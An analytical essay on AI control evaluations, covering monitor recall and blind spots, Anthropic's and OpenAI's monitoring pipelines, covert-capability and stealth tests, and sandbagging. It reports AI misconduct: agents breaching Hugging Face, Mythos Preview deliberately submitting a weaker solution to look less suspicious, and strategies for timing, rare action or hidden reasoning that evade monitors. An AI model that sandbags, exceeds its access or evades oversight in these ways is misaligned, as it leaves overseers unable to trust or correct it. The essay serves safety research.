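The Minimal-LinuxBench row is especially useful because it includes only the 69 attempts in which Mythos Preview achieved the harmful objective, and a risk estimate depends on recall for competent attempts like these. For the earlier version, this recall was well below the recall on most of the other benchmark sets.

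The human attacks come from a METR staff member who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. They test whether someone who has studied this particular monitor can evade it, whereas the benchmarks mostly test whether it recognises typical misbehaviour. The tester found a strategy that the monitor almost never flagged, and the improved version did no better against that strategy. The tester worked mostly against the earlier version, so three more weeks on the current one might have lowered the score of 7.5 out of 10 too. Anthropic reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those it already knew about, and that it has since patched some of the new ones.

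The bottom row shows that the current version, which has better recall, also flags 1 per cent of ordinary traffic, more than three times as much as before. The output monitor flags 1.2 per cent. Some of these flags may be correct, since ordinary traffic may contain real misbehaviour. A recall figure means little without the flag rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

Even a low flag rate hides real attacks among false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 sessions a week, one of them harmful, and the monitor flags 1 per cent. Reviewers must then check about 1,000 flags to find one attack. Anthropic addresses this with a second stage that filters out about 95 per cent of the flags and summarises the rest, so researchers read around 50 records a week. In the example, the second stage would leave about 50 flags, and reviewers could catch the attack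 only if it was still among them.

Anthropic tested this only lightly. It planted the five transcripts from its internal red-team exercise in one day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With so small a sample, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Anthropic ran no comparable test on the flags from the output monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. Mythos Preview also twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions that the model took inside the company, along with some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

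When a researcher sees a worrying record, staff report it on Anthropic's internal messaging system and judge how much effort it deserves. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment but perhaps not subtle cases, and it has not evaluated how well they work. The evidence for these monitors is therefore good on recall against ordinary misbehaviour but limited on the second stage, and confidence in the response is based mostly on expectation.

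### Five attempts, and one blind spot

A monitor gets another chance each time the model attacks. If its recall is 70 per cent and the model makes five attempts, with an independent chance of a miss each time, the probability that the monitor misses all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24 per cent

This is the probability that the company never learns it has been under attack. For recoverable harm, that is close to the figure the company needs, since one catch lets staff search the records for the other attempts. For irreversible harm, the company needs the probability that at least one attempt gets through. At this recall, that is about 83 per cent if the agent keeps working and 30 per cent if the company shuts it down at the first catch.

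The 0.24 per cent also depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 10 per cent of attackers know a blind spot that always works, and that the monitor has 70 per cent recall against everyone else. Then the chance that it misses all five attempts is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 10.2 per cent

This is about 42 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the attackers who know the blind spot. Further attempts can't bring the total below 10 per cent. For a single model, the 10 per cent can represent the evaluator's uncertainty about whether the model knows the blind spot.

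An ordinary recall test can hide the problem. If the evaluator tests a random mix of these attackers once each, the monitor misses 37 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who assumes that attempts are independent would then put the chance of missing all five at 0.37 to the fifth power, or 0.7 per cent, which is about a fifteenth of the true figure. Evaluators should therefore report recall for each attack strategy and give the worst result as well as the average.

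The near-zero row in Anthropic's table shows at least one blind spot, so the deployment's safety depends on whether the model knows about it and can use it, which Anthropic argues is unlikely. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, the model did not name them. The model also gets no feedback on which attacks go unnoticed, so it can't learn by trial and error as the human tester did. When models wrote the attacks, some of them with details of the best strategy, the monitor flagged 14 of 15.

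This is reasonable evidence about one model at one time. Anthropic admits that its defence relies significantly on obscurity and would be weaker if someone had poisoned the model's training data with instructions for evading it, though it considers such poisoning very unlikely. The argument also assumes that the model's covert capability is too limited for it to work out an evasion without revealing the plan. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a control argument assume the model uses the best available strategy, and the table alone can't show that the monitor would catch such a model.

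### Would a misaligned model attack only once?

Repeated attempts are only useful to the monitor if the model makes them. Anthropic expects that it would. It supposes that a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is then

P(exactly one) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent. So with many opportunities, even a model that attacks at this ideal rate has about a 63 per cent chance of attacking either never or more than once. With three opportunities, that chance is already about 56 per cent. (Anthropic's footnote omits a "1 −" from the formula, but its numbers are right.) In practice a model is unlikely to hit the ideal rate, which makes a single attack even less likely.

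The calculation is correct, but it supports a control evaluation less than it seems to. At the ideal rate and with many opportunities, the 63 per cent consists of a 37 per cent chance of no attack and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. A control evaluation assumes that the model attacks, so the cases with no attack must be excluded, and 58 per cent of the remaining cases have exactly one attack. Anthropic's stronger statement, that a model which attacks at least once would probably attack several times, holds in this calculation only if the expected number of attacks is above about 1.26. Among models that attack at least once, the chance of attacking only once is about 3 per cent if the expected number is five, and about 95 per cent if it is 0.1. A model that rarely attacks is less dangerous for that reason, but this is an argument about its propensity to attack.

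Independence can also fail in either direction. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they may share a tendency to attack, and whatever leads one copy to attack may lead many others to attack too. Attacks then come in clusters, which makes an isolated attack less likely and supports Anthropic's conclusion.

The opposite happens if one attack makes the next less likely. Anthropic makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. A model could also wait for an event it expects to happen only once. Copies that can leave notes for one another could agree that only one of them will act. The agents in OpenAI's training runs found a channel for such notes in May, although nobody has reported that they used it for this purpose. Anthropic considers it unlikely that complicated plans would spread among many copies of Mythos Preview without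 a person or monitor noticing.

Even several attacks may all go undetected. If a monitor has 70 per cent recall and its misses are independent, it has a 91 per cent chance of flagging at least one of two attempts. If both attempts use the same blind spot, that chance is close to zero. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the model's decisions to attack being independent of one another, and on the monitor's mistakes being independent too.

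### OpenAI's system before and after July

OpenAI's monitoring failed in July mainly because it didn't cover enough of the company's work. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the training runs and other model uses that involved tools. Henry quotes OpenAI's later finding that its new system would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face". This is plausible, and a day would have been plenty of time to stop the agents, but OpenAI tested the system in hindsight, on an incident it had already studied.

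The new system, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, has several stages. Activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, run on every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, AI systems that use increasing amounts of computing power. The investigators check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

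The stages exist mainly because close inspection takes a lot of computing power. Suppose that a full investigation uses ten times as much as the session it examines. Investigating every session would add 1,000 per cent to the computing power used, but investigating only the 1 per cent that look suspicious would add 10 per cent. OpenAI puts the overhead of its whole system at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used by the models it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The company says it will not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The drawback is that the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, so the recall of the whole system can't exceed the recall of its first stage.

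OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as its Sol models. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a more capable model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because the teams don't have to prove that an attack is happening before they stop it.

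For the final step, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the system itself goes down. Most of the delay therefore comes from investigation and human judgement. If both half-hours run to their limit, an agent has an hour. At the earlier example's limit of 10 megabits per second, it could send out about 4.5 gigabytes. That is only 0.2 per cent of the 2-terabyte model, so the system could stop a theft of the weights at that rate, but 4.5 gigabytes could hold a huge number of confidential documents, and a password could be sent out long before the system acted. The agent would have more than an hour if the monitoring didn't surface the activity as soon as it started.

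An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by the blogger thezvi, worries that monitoring software will sometimes go down and that people will stop looking at alerts if too many are false or minor. Control Room partly addresses the first problem, because the models halt if the stop system fails. For full protection, the models would also have to halt whenever the monitors failed, and roon doubts that people will accept this on every system.

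OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a detection system that, by late October, had four automated layers followed by a human response. The automated layers were activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic.

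Unlike the other tests, an audit can find misbehaviour in real use that the monitor missed and nobody thought to simulate. An auditor closely reads a random sample of sessions that the monitor did not flag. If 3,000 such sessions contain no harm, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 0.1 per cent of all unflagged sessions are harmful. That is good evidence against common misbehaviour, but it provides almost no evidence about an attack that occurs once in a million sessions, so audits can't replace red-teaming.

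### Why a model's reasoning can become less informative

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This reasoning often reveals an intention before the model acts on it, or explains an action that would otherwise look innocent. But training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second model could read a reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it exploiting loopholes. But when the researchers penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent.

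Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make a monitor much less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning, and that a monitor catches exactly the shortcuts the model mentions. The monitor's recall is 90 per cent. If a penalty on the reasoning then leads the model to take the same 100 shortcuts but mention only 60, the same monitor's recall drops to 60 per cent. The number of flags also drops by a third, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model had improved. This is a strong reason not to penalise the reasoning.

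A developer can create the same pressure without an explicit penalty. According to thezvi, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI about this risk in its new system. If the company stops a training episode because the monitor caught the model hacking, then continues training without that episode, doesn't this select for models that fool the monitor? Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed work and that the company was trying to be careful. The October description of the system has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. The concern also applies to activation classifiers, since rewarding a model for not setting them off could teach it to evade them.

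How much a monitor loses when the reasoning stops being informative depends on what else it can see. In Anthropic's tests, removing direct discussion of the harmful goal from the SHADE-Arena reasoning made almost no difference: the output monitor flagged 97 per cent of attempts instead of 96. The monitor that also sees the prompt flagged 94 per cent of attempts by a model that did not reason in writing, compared with 97 per cent with reasoning. This second comparison probably understates the loss, because a model that can't reason in writing may also be clumsier and so easier to catch. Still, these monitors seem to get much of their information from the model's actions.

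Henry argues that developers should analyse a model's internal computations as well as read its output, and notes that the reports on the July incident mention no such analysis of the models involved. OpenAI's activation classifiers are a step towards this. Tools for deeper analysis are less mature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks by agents in complex environments.

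## How is it shown that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Anthropic's case for its monitoring depended partly on the claim that Mythos Preview was unlikely to find and exploit the monitor's blind spot. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that a firewall is closed. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because the test may have been poor or the model may not have tried.

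### The inability argument, step by step

Suppose the software company wants to claim that its coding agent could not steal confidential files even with an open network and no monitoring. Its evaluators first list the ways the agent might do it. The agent could search the company's machines for a forgotten password, exploit a flaw in the file server, or trick an employee into sending the files. Each route requires several abilities, some of which depend on others. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe these abilities and their dependencies as a graph of capabilities in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, though they note that evaluators rarely write the graph down.

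Next, the evaluators design proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for parts of an attack. The argument works only if anyone who could carry out the attack could also do the proxy task:

able to do the harm ⇒ able to do the proxy task

so: unable to do the proxy task ⇒ unable to do the harm

Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that breaks into its developer's servers to steal the weights of a more powerful model. Their proxy task is to identify weaknesses in how the server checks logins, given a list of relevant information. A model that fails even with this information is unlikely to succeed on a live server. But failing the task rules out only one route, and the model could still get in if an employee had left a password in a log file.

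A good proxy task is easier than the real attack, so a model that fails it is probably unable to carry out the attack. If the model passes, the developer has learned little about whether it could carry out the attack, and has to design a harder task or stop arguing that the model lacks the capability.

The third step is elicitation. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best method: the red team performs the proxy task itself, and the developer trains the model on those demonstrations. If the model still can't do the task, that is strong evidence that it lacks the capability, at least for the strategies the red team demonstrated. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence, because it strengthens only behaviour that the model happens to try. Balesni and colleagues also want evaluators to use the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and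 a way of working through a long task) and to keep correcting the model's mistakes until performance stops improving.

The evaluators then run the test and count the successes. As with attempts to escape a sandbox, a model that fails every time may still have a low rate of success. For example, a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would fail every attempt in more than a third of tests with 50 attempts each.

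The last step is to argue that the model will keep failing throughout its deployment. It may become more capable as it learns from documents it reads at work, as the developer updates it, or as engineers write better scaffolding. A developer can repeat the tests during deployment or show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. If the model fails even these, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a system with such a margin. They think inability arguments could be very strong but expect them to stop working for highly capable systems. An AI system that could do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

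### Why a failed test sets no firm ceiling

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, illustrate this with a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times. A safety case that took 5 per cent as the model's limit would have badly underestimated what it could do.

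More runs of the same test don't fix this. Let *a* be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *e* be the probability that the elicitation would bring it out if it did. Assuming that a model without the ability always fails,

P(able, given that it failed) = a(1 − e) / [a(1 − e) + (1 − a)]

Suppose the probability *a* that a model has the capability is 20 per cent before testing, and the probability *e* that a test would reveal the capability if the model had it is 80 per cent. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the capability falls to about 5 per cent. If *e* is 50 per cent, that probability falls only to about 11 per cent. A thousand more failures would barely lower it if they all had the same cause, such as a bad prompt. A failure under better elicitation would lower it more, but nobody knows how to measure *e* directly.

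Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, is probably a weaker step in a control evaluation than the red team's search for routes to harm, although Clymer and colleagues find that search hard to defend. A route the red team misses often needs the same general skills as the routes on its list, so the existing proxy tasks still provide some information about it. Poor elicitation makes every result too low. Barnett and Thiergart add that in cases of human misuse, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the misusers. But a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has learned to draw out.

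They conclude that a failed evaluation does not by itself give strong evidence that a capability is missing. This is right for a model that narrowly fails, or that does some parts of a task well and might pick up the rest from material it reads, but it is too pessimistic for a model that fails by a wide margin. For example, no prompt is likely to turn GPT-2 into a competent hacker. On many dangerous tasks, however, leading models no longer fail by a wide margin.

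### Unable to do it, or unable to do it unnoticed

"The model can't steal the files" can mean that it can't steal them under any conditions, that it can't do so without leaving obvious traces, or that it fails so often that it would have little chance on a first try. In the last case, whether the model counts as able depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, independently. An agent that can try 30 times without consequences has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. If the company shuts it down after the first failure, its chance is 10 per cent.

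It is easier to show that a model can't do a dangerous task unnoticed, or that it needs many tries, than to show that it can't do the task at all. But a model that can't act unnoticed is harmless only if somebody is watching, and a model that needs many tries is harmless only if a failure has consequences. Neither condition is needed if the model can't do the task at all.

*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, described how companies had justified releasing models by pointing to the models' incompetence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops control evaluations, predicted in the article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was roughly right about the plain form of the argument. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic already treated the model's limits as strong reassurance only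 against harms that would require long, highly reliable work and evasion of detection. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

Two months later, Anthropic largely gave up the plain argument. It wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task its six routes to harm require, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and freedom to fail and retry. It therefore generally relied only on limits to what the model could do covertly or reliably. Hacking tests also undermined the plain argument. The blogger kenhuangus reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in every trial. By August, OpenAI had similar doubts about Astra. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,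 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had also become less confident in one of its own assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements between models.

Shlegeris's forecast was wrong only if it meant every kind of inability argument. Anthropic still uses the narrower kind as a central argument. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the company's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

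### Can Mythos Preview act without giving itself away?

In its April update, Anthropic divided covert capability into three abilities: reasoning without writing it down, keeping a secret, and choosing the right moment to act.

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, but it makes a narrower claim about hidden reasoning. If the written text does not mention a topic, the model must do any thinking about it within the computation that produces each token, which limits how sophisticated that thinking can be. Mythos Preview can handle much longer mathematical problems with written reasoning than without it. It solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was apparently not hiding information in the exact wording. It does seem to gain a little from writing meaningless filler, such as a count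 from one to three, but filler permits almost no step-by-step thought. This is fairly good evidence against hidden reasoning about complicated plans, but weaker evidence against harms that take little planning, which Anthropic acknowledges may include subtle sandbagging.

Two tests measured whether Mythos Preview could complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On SHADE-Arena, it succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8 per cent of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0 per cent for earlier models. On Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic thinks is closer to real work inside the company, it did slightly better or slightly worse than earlier Claude models, depending on the settings.

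A rate of 3.8 per cent is low, but the model exceeded a limit that every earlier model had shown. The rate is also per attempt, so if the company let the model continue after each failure, 20 independent attempts would give it about a 54 per cent chance of at least one unnoticed success.

The figures from these tests depend partly on how the model was prompted and trained. The prompt contains the secret instructions, so the model has to avoid repeating something it has just read. A model that had learned its goal in training might find concealment easier, in which case the tests understate the danger. Because of a technical error, the software that assigned rewards also had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. This may have taught the model to control what it writes in its reasoning, but Anthropic does not know how large the effect was.

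In the secret-password test, researchers gave the model a password to keep secret, and another AI model tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent Claude model kept the secret reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 did worse by similar amounts. Anthropic thinks a misaligned model this bad at keeping secrets would probably have accidentally revealed something during testing. The result is less relevant to theft by a coding agent, which doesn't have to talk to a persistent interrogator.

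Anthropic had no test designed to measure how well a model chooses the right moment to act, so it adapted the two side-task tests. It told the model to be careful and to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. With the most successful prompt, Mythos Preview attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded unnoticed in about 35 per cent of the attempts. If this reflected a general skill at recognising its best opportunities, the model would be much more dangerous than its average success rate suggests.

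The evidence for such a skill is weak. The figure comes from a single task, which may be easy to do unnoticed. It is also the best result from several prompts, and the best result tends to be a lucky one. On Minimal-LinuxBench, the same prompt made the model attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often on those it chose. Anthropic thinks the SHADE-Arena result was either a coincidence or a sign that chances of success are easier to judge there. One task isn't enough to tell which, so the result is equally weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

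A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it acts harmfully in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 1,000 sessions has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. In a deployment with 100,000 sessions a week, the same model would act harmfully about ten times. To do this, it must be able to act at a chosen low rate even though sessions share no memory.

In the rare-action test, a model has to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 managed this when the prompt contained an obvious random string and when researchers explained how to generate randomness. Mythos Preview acted too rarely even with the random string. Its transcripts show a habit that Anthropic calls "yes-aversion", in which the model began to doubt its procedure when the procedure required it to act. In more realistic conditions, without such help, every model's rate fell to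 zero. This result is better evidence than the 35 per cent result because the test was artificially easy. The models could reason openly about the decision, which a model hiding from a monitor could not do.

Anthropic concludes that it has moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview can't reliably carry out complex covert tasks. That conclusion seems fair for April 2026, but this limit on capability is weakening. In a later assessment, Anthropic ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks.

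### Google DeepMind's stealth tests

Google DeepMind has built an inability argument on the same idea, with different tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (understanding its own deployment and being able to use that understanding) and the stealth of a top human. They reason that stealth must be this high because ordinary workplace oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs.

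This safety case requires a model to lack only one of two capabilities, stealth or situational awareness. The researchers wrote five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges, and they treat the argument as valid until a model passes at least four of the former and nine of the latter. A model passes a stealth challenge if it outperforms the better half of the people who tried it, and a situational awareness challenge if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers describe the exact thresholds as somewhat arbitrary. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually with 50 attempts at each challenge.

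| Stealth challenge | The model's hidden aim | Best result | Did any model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make a user miss a meeting and hide the evidence | 65 points out of 100 | No |
| Decision sabotage | Get a person to hire the weaker applicant without becoming suspicious | 45% success | Yes |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules to work faster while avoiding occasional checks | 49% of the maximum score | Yes |
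| Classifier evasion | Slip secret information past an imperfect monitor that reads every email | 16% success | No |
| Oversight pattern | Work out which emails the monitor skips | 35% success | Yes |

No model passed more than two stealth challenges or three situational awareness challenges, so the argument held for all of them, though by uneven margins. On the first challenge, most models scored below 20, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, scored 65. More reasoning within the same model generation had closed most of the gap with the best humans, who averaged 76.

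Without sabotage, people in the hiring challenge almost always chose the right applicant. With a sabotaging assistant, they chose wrongly between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. Two Gemini models were more successful saboteurs than humans, though the difference was not statistically significant. Phuong and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to speed, because participants relied less on a slow human assistant. The models therefore did not need a sophisticated strategy, and a test for sophisticated strategies alone could miss this kind of harm.

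The limits on situational awareness may be easy to remove. Models often failed because they did not notice a setting that restricted them, such as a disabled tool. When the researchers told them about the relevant settings, they succeeded far more often. An instruction file in a real deployment could supply the same information, so a safety case should not rely much on the model failing to discover it.

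The human baselines are also small, with only five people on two of the challenges. And the researchers took no measures against sandbagging.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their monitors no access to the models' reasoning, whereas Anthropic's side-task monitors could read it. A model that plans sabotage openly in its reasoning but acts discreetly could therefore pass Google DeepMind's challenges and fail Anthropic's. The Google DeepMind result is more useful for a deployment whose monitors see only actions.

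All seven models are now well behind the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels", and its *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes one for stealth and situational awareness.

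### Sandbagging, and the replies to it

All of this evidence depends on the model having tried. A misaligned model that wants more freedom has a reason to fail a test of dangerous abilities if it can tell what the test is for. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview can probably recognise its side-task tests as evaluations. Google DeepMind's Gemini models also recognise some scenarios as tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that this usually leads them to act more safely, though occasionally to misbehave. This change in behaviour directly distorts measures of propensity, but it distorts a capability test only if the model also holds back effort. An evaluator who sees a low score can't easily tell whether the model held back or lacked the ability.

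A model is more likely to underperform deliberately when it can tell from the test that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. This is plain from a task about deceiving a monitor, but a mathematics problem gives no hint of it.

Researchers have already found a mild case of sandbagging. In a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several solutions that were unfairly good, and it deliberately submitted one with a lower score to look less suspicious. The researchers found this by reading the transcript, where the model had not hidden its reasoning. Later monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but this is only mildly reassuring because monitoring would miss skilled sandbagging.

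The most direct reply is training. If evaluators fine-tune a model on good solutions to tasks like those in the test, a model that has the ability should find it hard to keep failing. Balesni and colleagues set out what this requires:

- The model must not be able to resist the training. A model might in theory steer its own training to keep an ability hidden, though this may be far beyond current systems.
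- The demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's own best work. Examples from a model that is itself sandbagging would teach more sandbagging.
- The demonstrations must suit the model. If they solve physics problems with equations, and the model is much better at writing simulations, the training may lower its score.
- The training tasks must closely resemble the test. This is difficult for long tasks, because each step the model takes leads it further from the examples.

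Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of. Training for secrecy could also distort the result. If Anthropic rewarded the model for escaping a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model might become much better at hiding than any ordinary version, and the test would then overstate the danger. The company suggests training the model to have a hidden goal and then measuring whether it can keep that goal secret in normal work.

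For the Mythos Preview side-task tests, Anthropic did no such training. It searched for better prompts, but these did not significantly raise the model's rate of unnoticed success on SHADE-Arena. It also tested a version trained to refuse fewer harmful requests, which did slightly worse. These results make it unlikely that refusals or a poor prompt caused the low scores, but they don't rule out other causes.

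Another way to check for sandbagging is to compare a model's scores with the trend across earlier models. If capabilities rise smoothly from one model to the next, a model that suddenly starts to sandbag should score below the trend. Anthropic observes that side-task scores have risen plausibly across generations, and doubts that Mythos Preview could have faked a score that fits, because the model would have to know roughly what its predecessors scored and then score within a narrow range.

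Comparing a model with the trend across earlier models works best when the models differ only in size or computing power, and Claude models differ in many other ways. Some abilities may also appear abruptly, so the trend may not be smooth. The comparison also doesn't help if earlier models were already sandbagging by a similar amount. Anthropic's own results don't always follow the trend. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on both the password and rare-action tests, even though Mythos Preview is much more capable in general. Anthropic finds this surprising but considers deliberate failure unlikely, because its researchers read many transcripts from the rare-action test and saw yes-aversion in all the models.

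The remaining reply is to look for signs of sandbagging in what the model writes. Failing convincingly takes planning, and if a model can plan only in writing, a reader should find the plan. Balesni and colleagues consider monitoring for sandbagging workable when a model's scheming is visible in its outputs, much harder to justify when the scheming is obfuscated so that a reader overlooks it, and currently impossible to justify when the model can scheme in its internal computation without writing anything down.

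This reply is partly circular for tests of covert capabilities. Evaluators trust the low score because the transcript contains no plan to fail, and they trust the transcript because low scores suggest that the model can't hide its plans. Balesni and colleagues warn developers against a related mistake, which is to assume that a model can't sandbag while testing it for the abilities that sandbagging requires. thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's August report, since a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise an evaluation, though he thinks the company's claim is probably true for now.

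The paraphrase test on mathematics partly avoids this circularity, because the model has little reason to do badly on it. Fine-tuning also partly avoids it, because it changes the model instead of trusting what the model writes. Fine-tuning is therefore the most valuable response to the circularity in the side-task tests, but Anthropic has not yet used it to check Mythos Preview's scores.

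## Do the three grounds fail separately or together?

When a model gets better at hiding its plans, two of the three grounds weaken together, because a capability limitation disappears and the monitors that depended on it catch less. A safety case that multiplies three small failure rates as if they were independent can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Suppose the software company from the earlier example estimates a 10 per cent chance that its coding agent is able to steal the files, a 10 per cent chance that an able agent gets past the sandbox, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody then stops it in time. The risk from one attempt is

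0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

The company then switches to a more able model. This one can certainly do the task, gets past the sandbox 30 per cent of the time, and after that escapes detection half the time:

1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent

The risk is 150 times higher, although nobody has changed the sandbox or the monitor. If the company had repeated only its capability test and kept the other two figures, it would have estimated the risk at 1 per cent, a fifteenth of the true value.

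The same mistake can happen with a single model if its ability is uncertain. Say the evaluators think the agent is equally likely to be as weak as the first model or as strong as the second. The average failure rates are then 55, 20 and 30 per cent, and their product is 3.3 per cent. But the true risk is the average of 0.1 and 15 per cent, or about 7.6 per cent. The chain rule gives this answer only with conditional rates. Most of the cases in which the agent is able involve the strong model, so the chance of passing the sandbox in those cases is about 28 per cent, and the chance of then escaping detection is about 49 per cent:

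0.55 × 0.28 × 0.49 ≈ 7.6 per cent

### How reliability engineers model a shared cause

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. Contaminated fuel, for example, could stop every emergency generator at a power plant. The simplest way to model this is the beta-factor method, which NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, describes along with more detailed ones. The method splits a component's failure probability *Q* into an independent part and a shared part:

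Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of failures whose cause disables the whole group. If any one of *n* identical components is enough to prevent harm, the chance that all of them fail is about

[(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and β, the share of those failures common to all three, is 10 per cent, the chance that all three fail together is about 1.07 per cent. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding more safeguards of the same kind can't bring the risk below 1 per cent, because the shared failures remain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards with a 10 per cent failure rate. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, and 10 per cent if they always fail together.

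The method assumes that a shared cause disables every component, and it ignores cases in which only some of them fail. According to the NRC, most plant operators have replaced it with more detailed models, but it can still be useful where data on common-cause failures are scarce. Data on AI safeguards are scarce, but a sandbox and a monitor are much less alike than two generators, and the shared cause that matters most here, the model's ability, increases with each release. A β estimated from this year's model could be far too low for next year's. The formula is more useful as a warning against multiplying small failure probabilities than as a way to estimate the risk.

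Engineers of critical systems try to limit common-cause failures by combining safeguards that work in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, complained that none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned this kind of diversity or defence in depth (several layers of protection). OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted at least the term "defence in depth", which they use for some of their safeguards.

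### Do different safeguards miss the same attacks?

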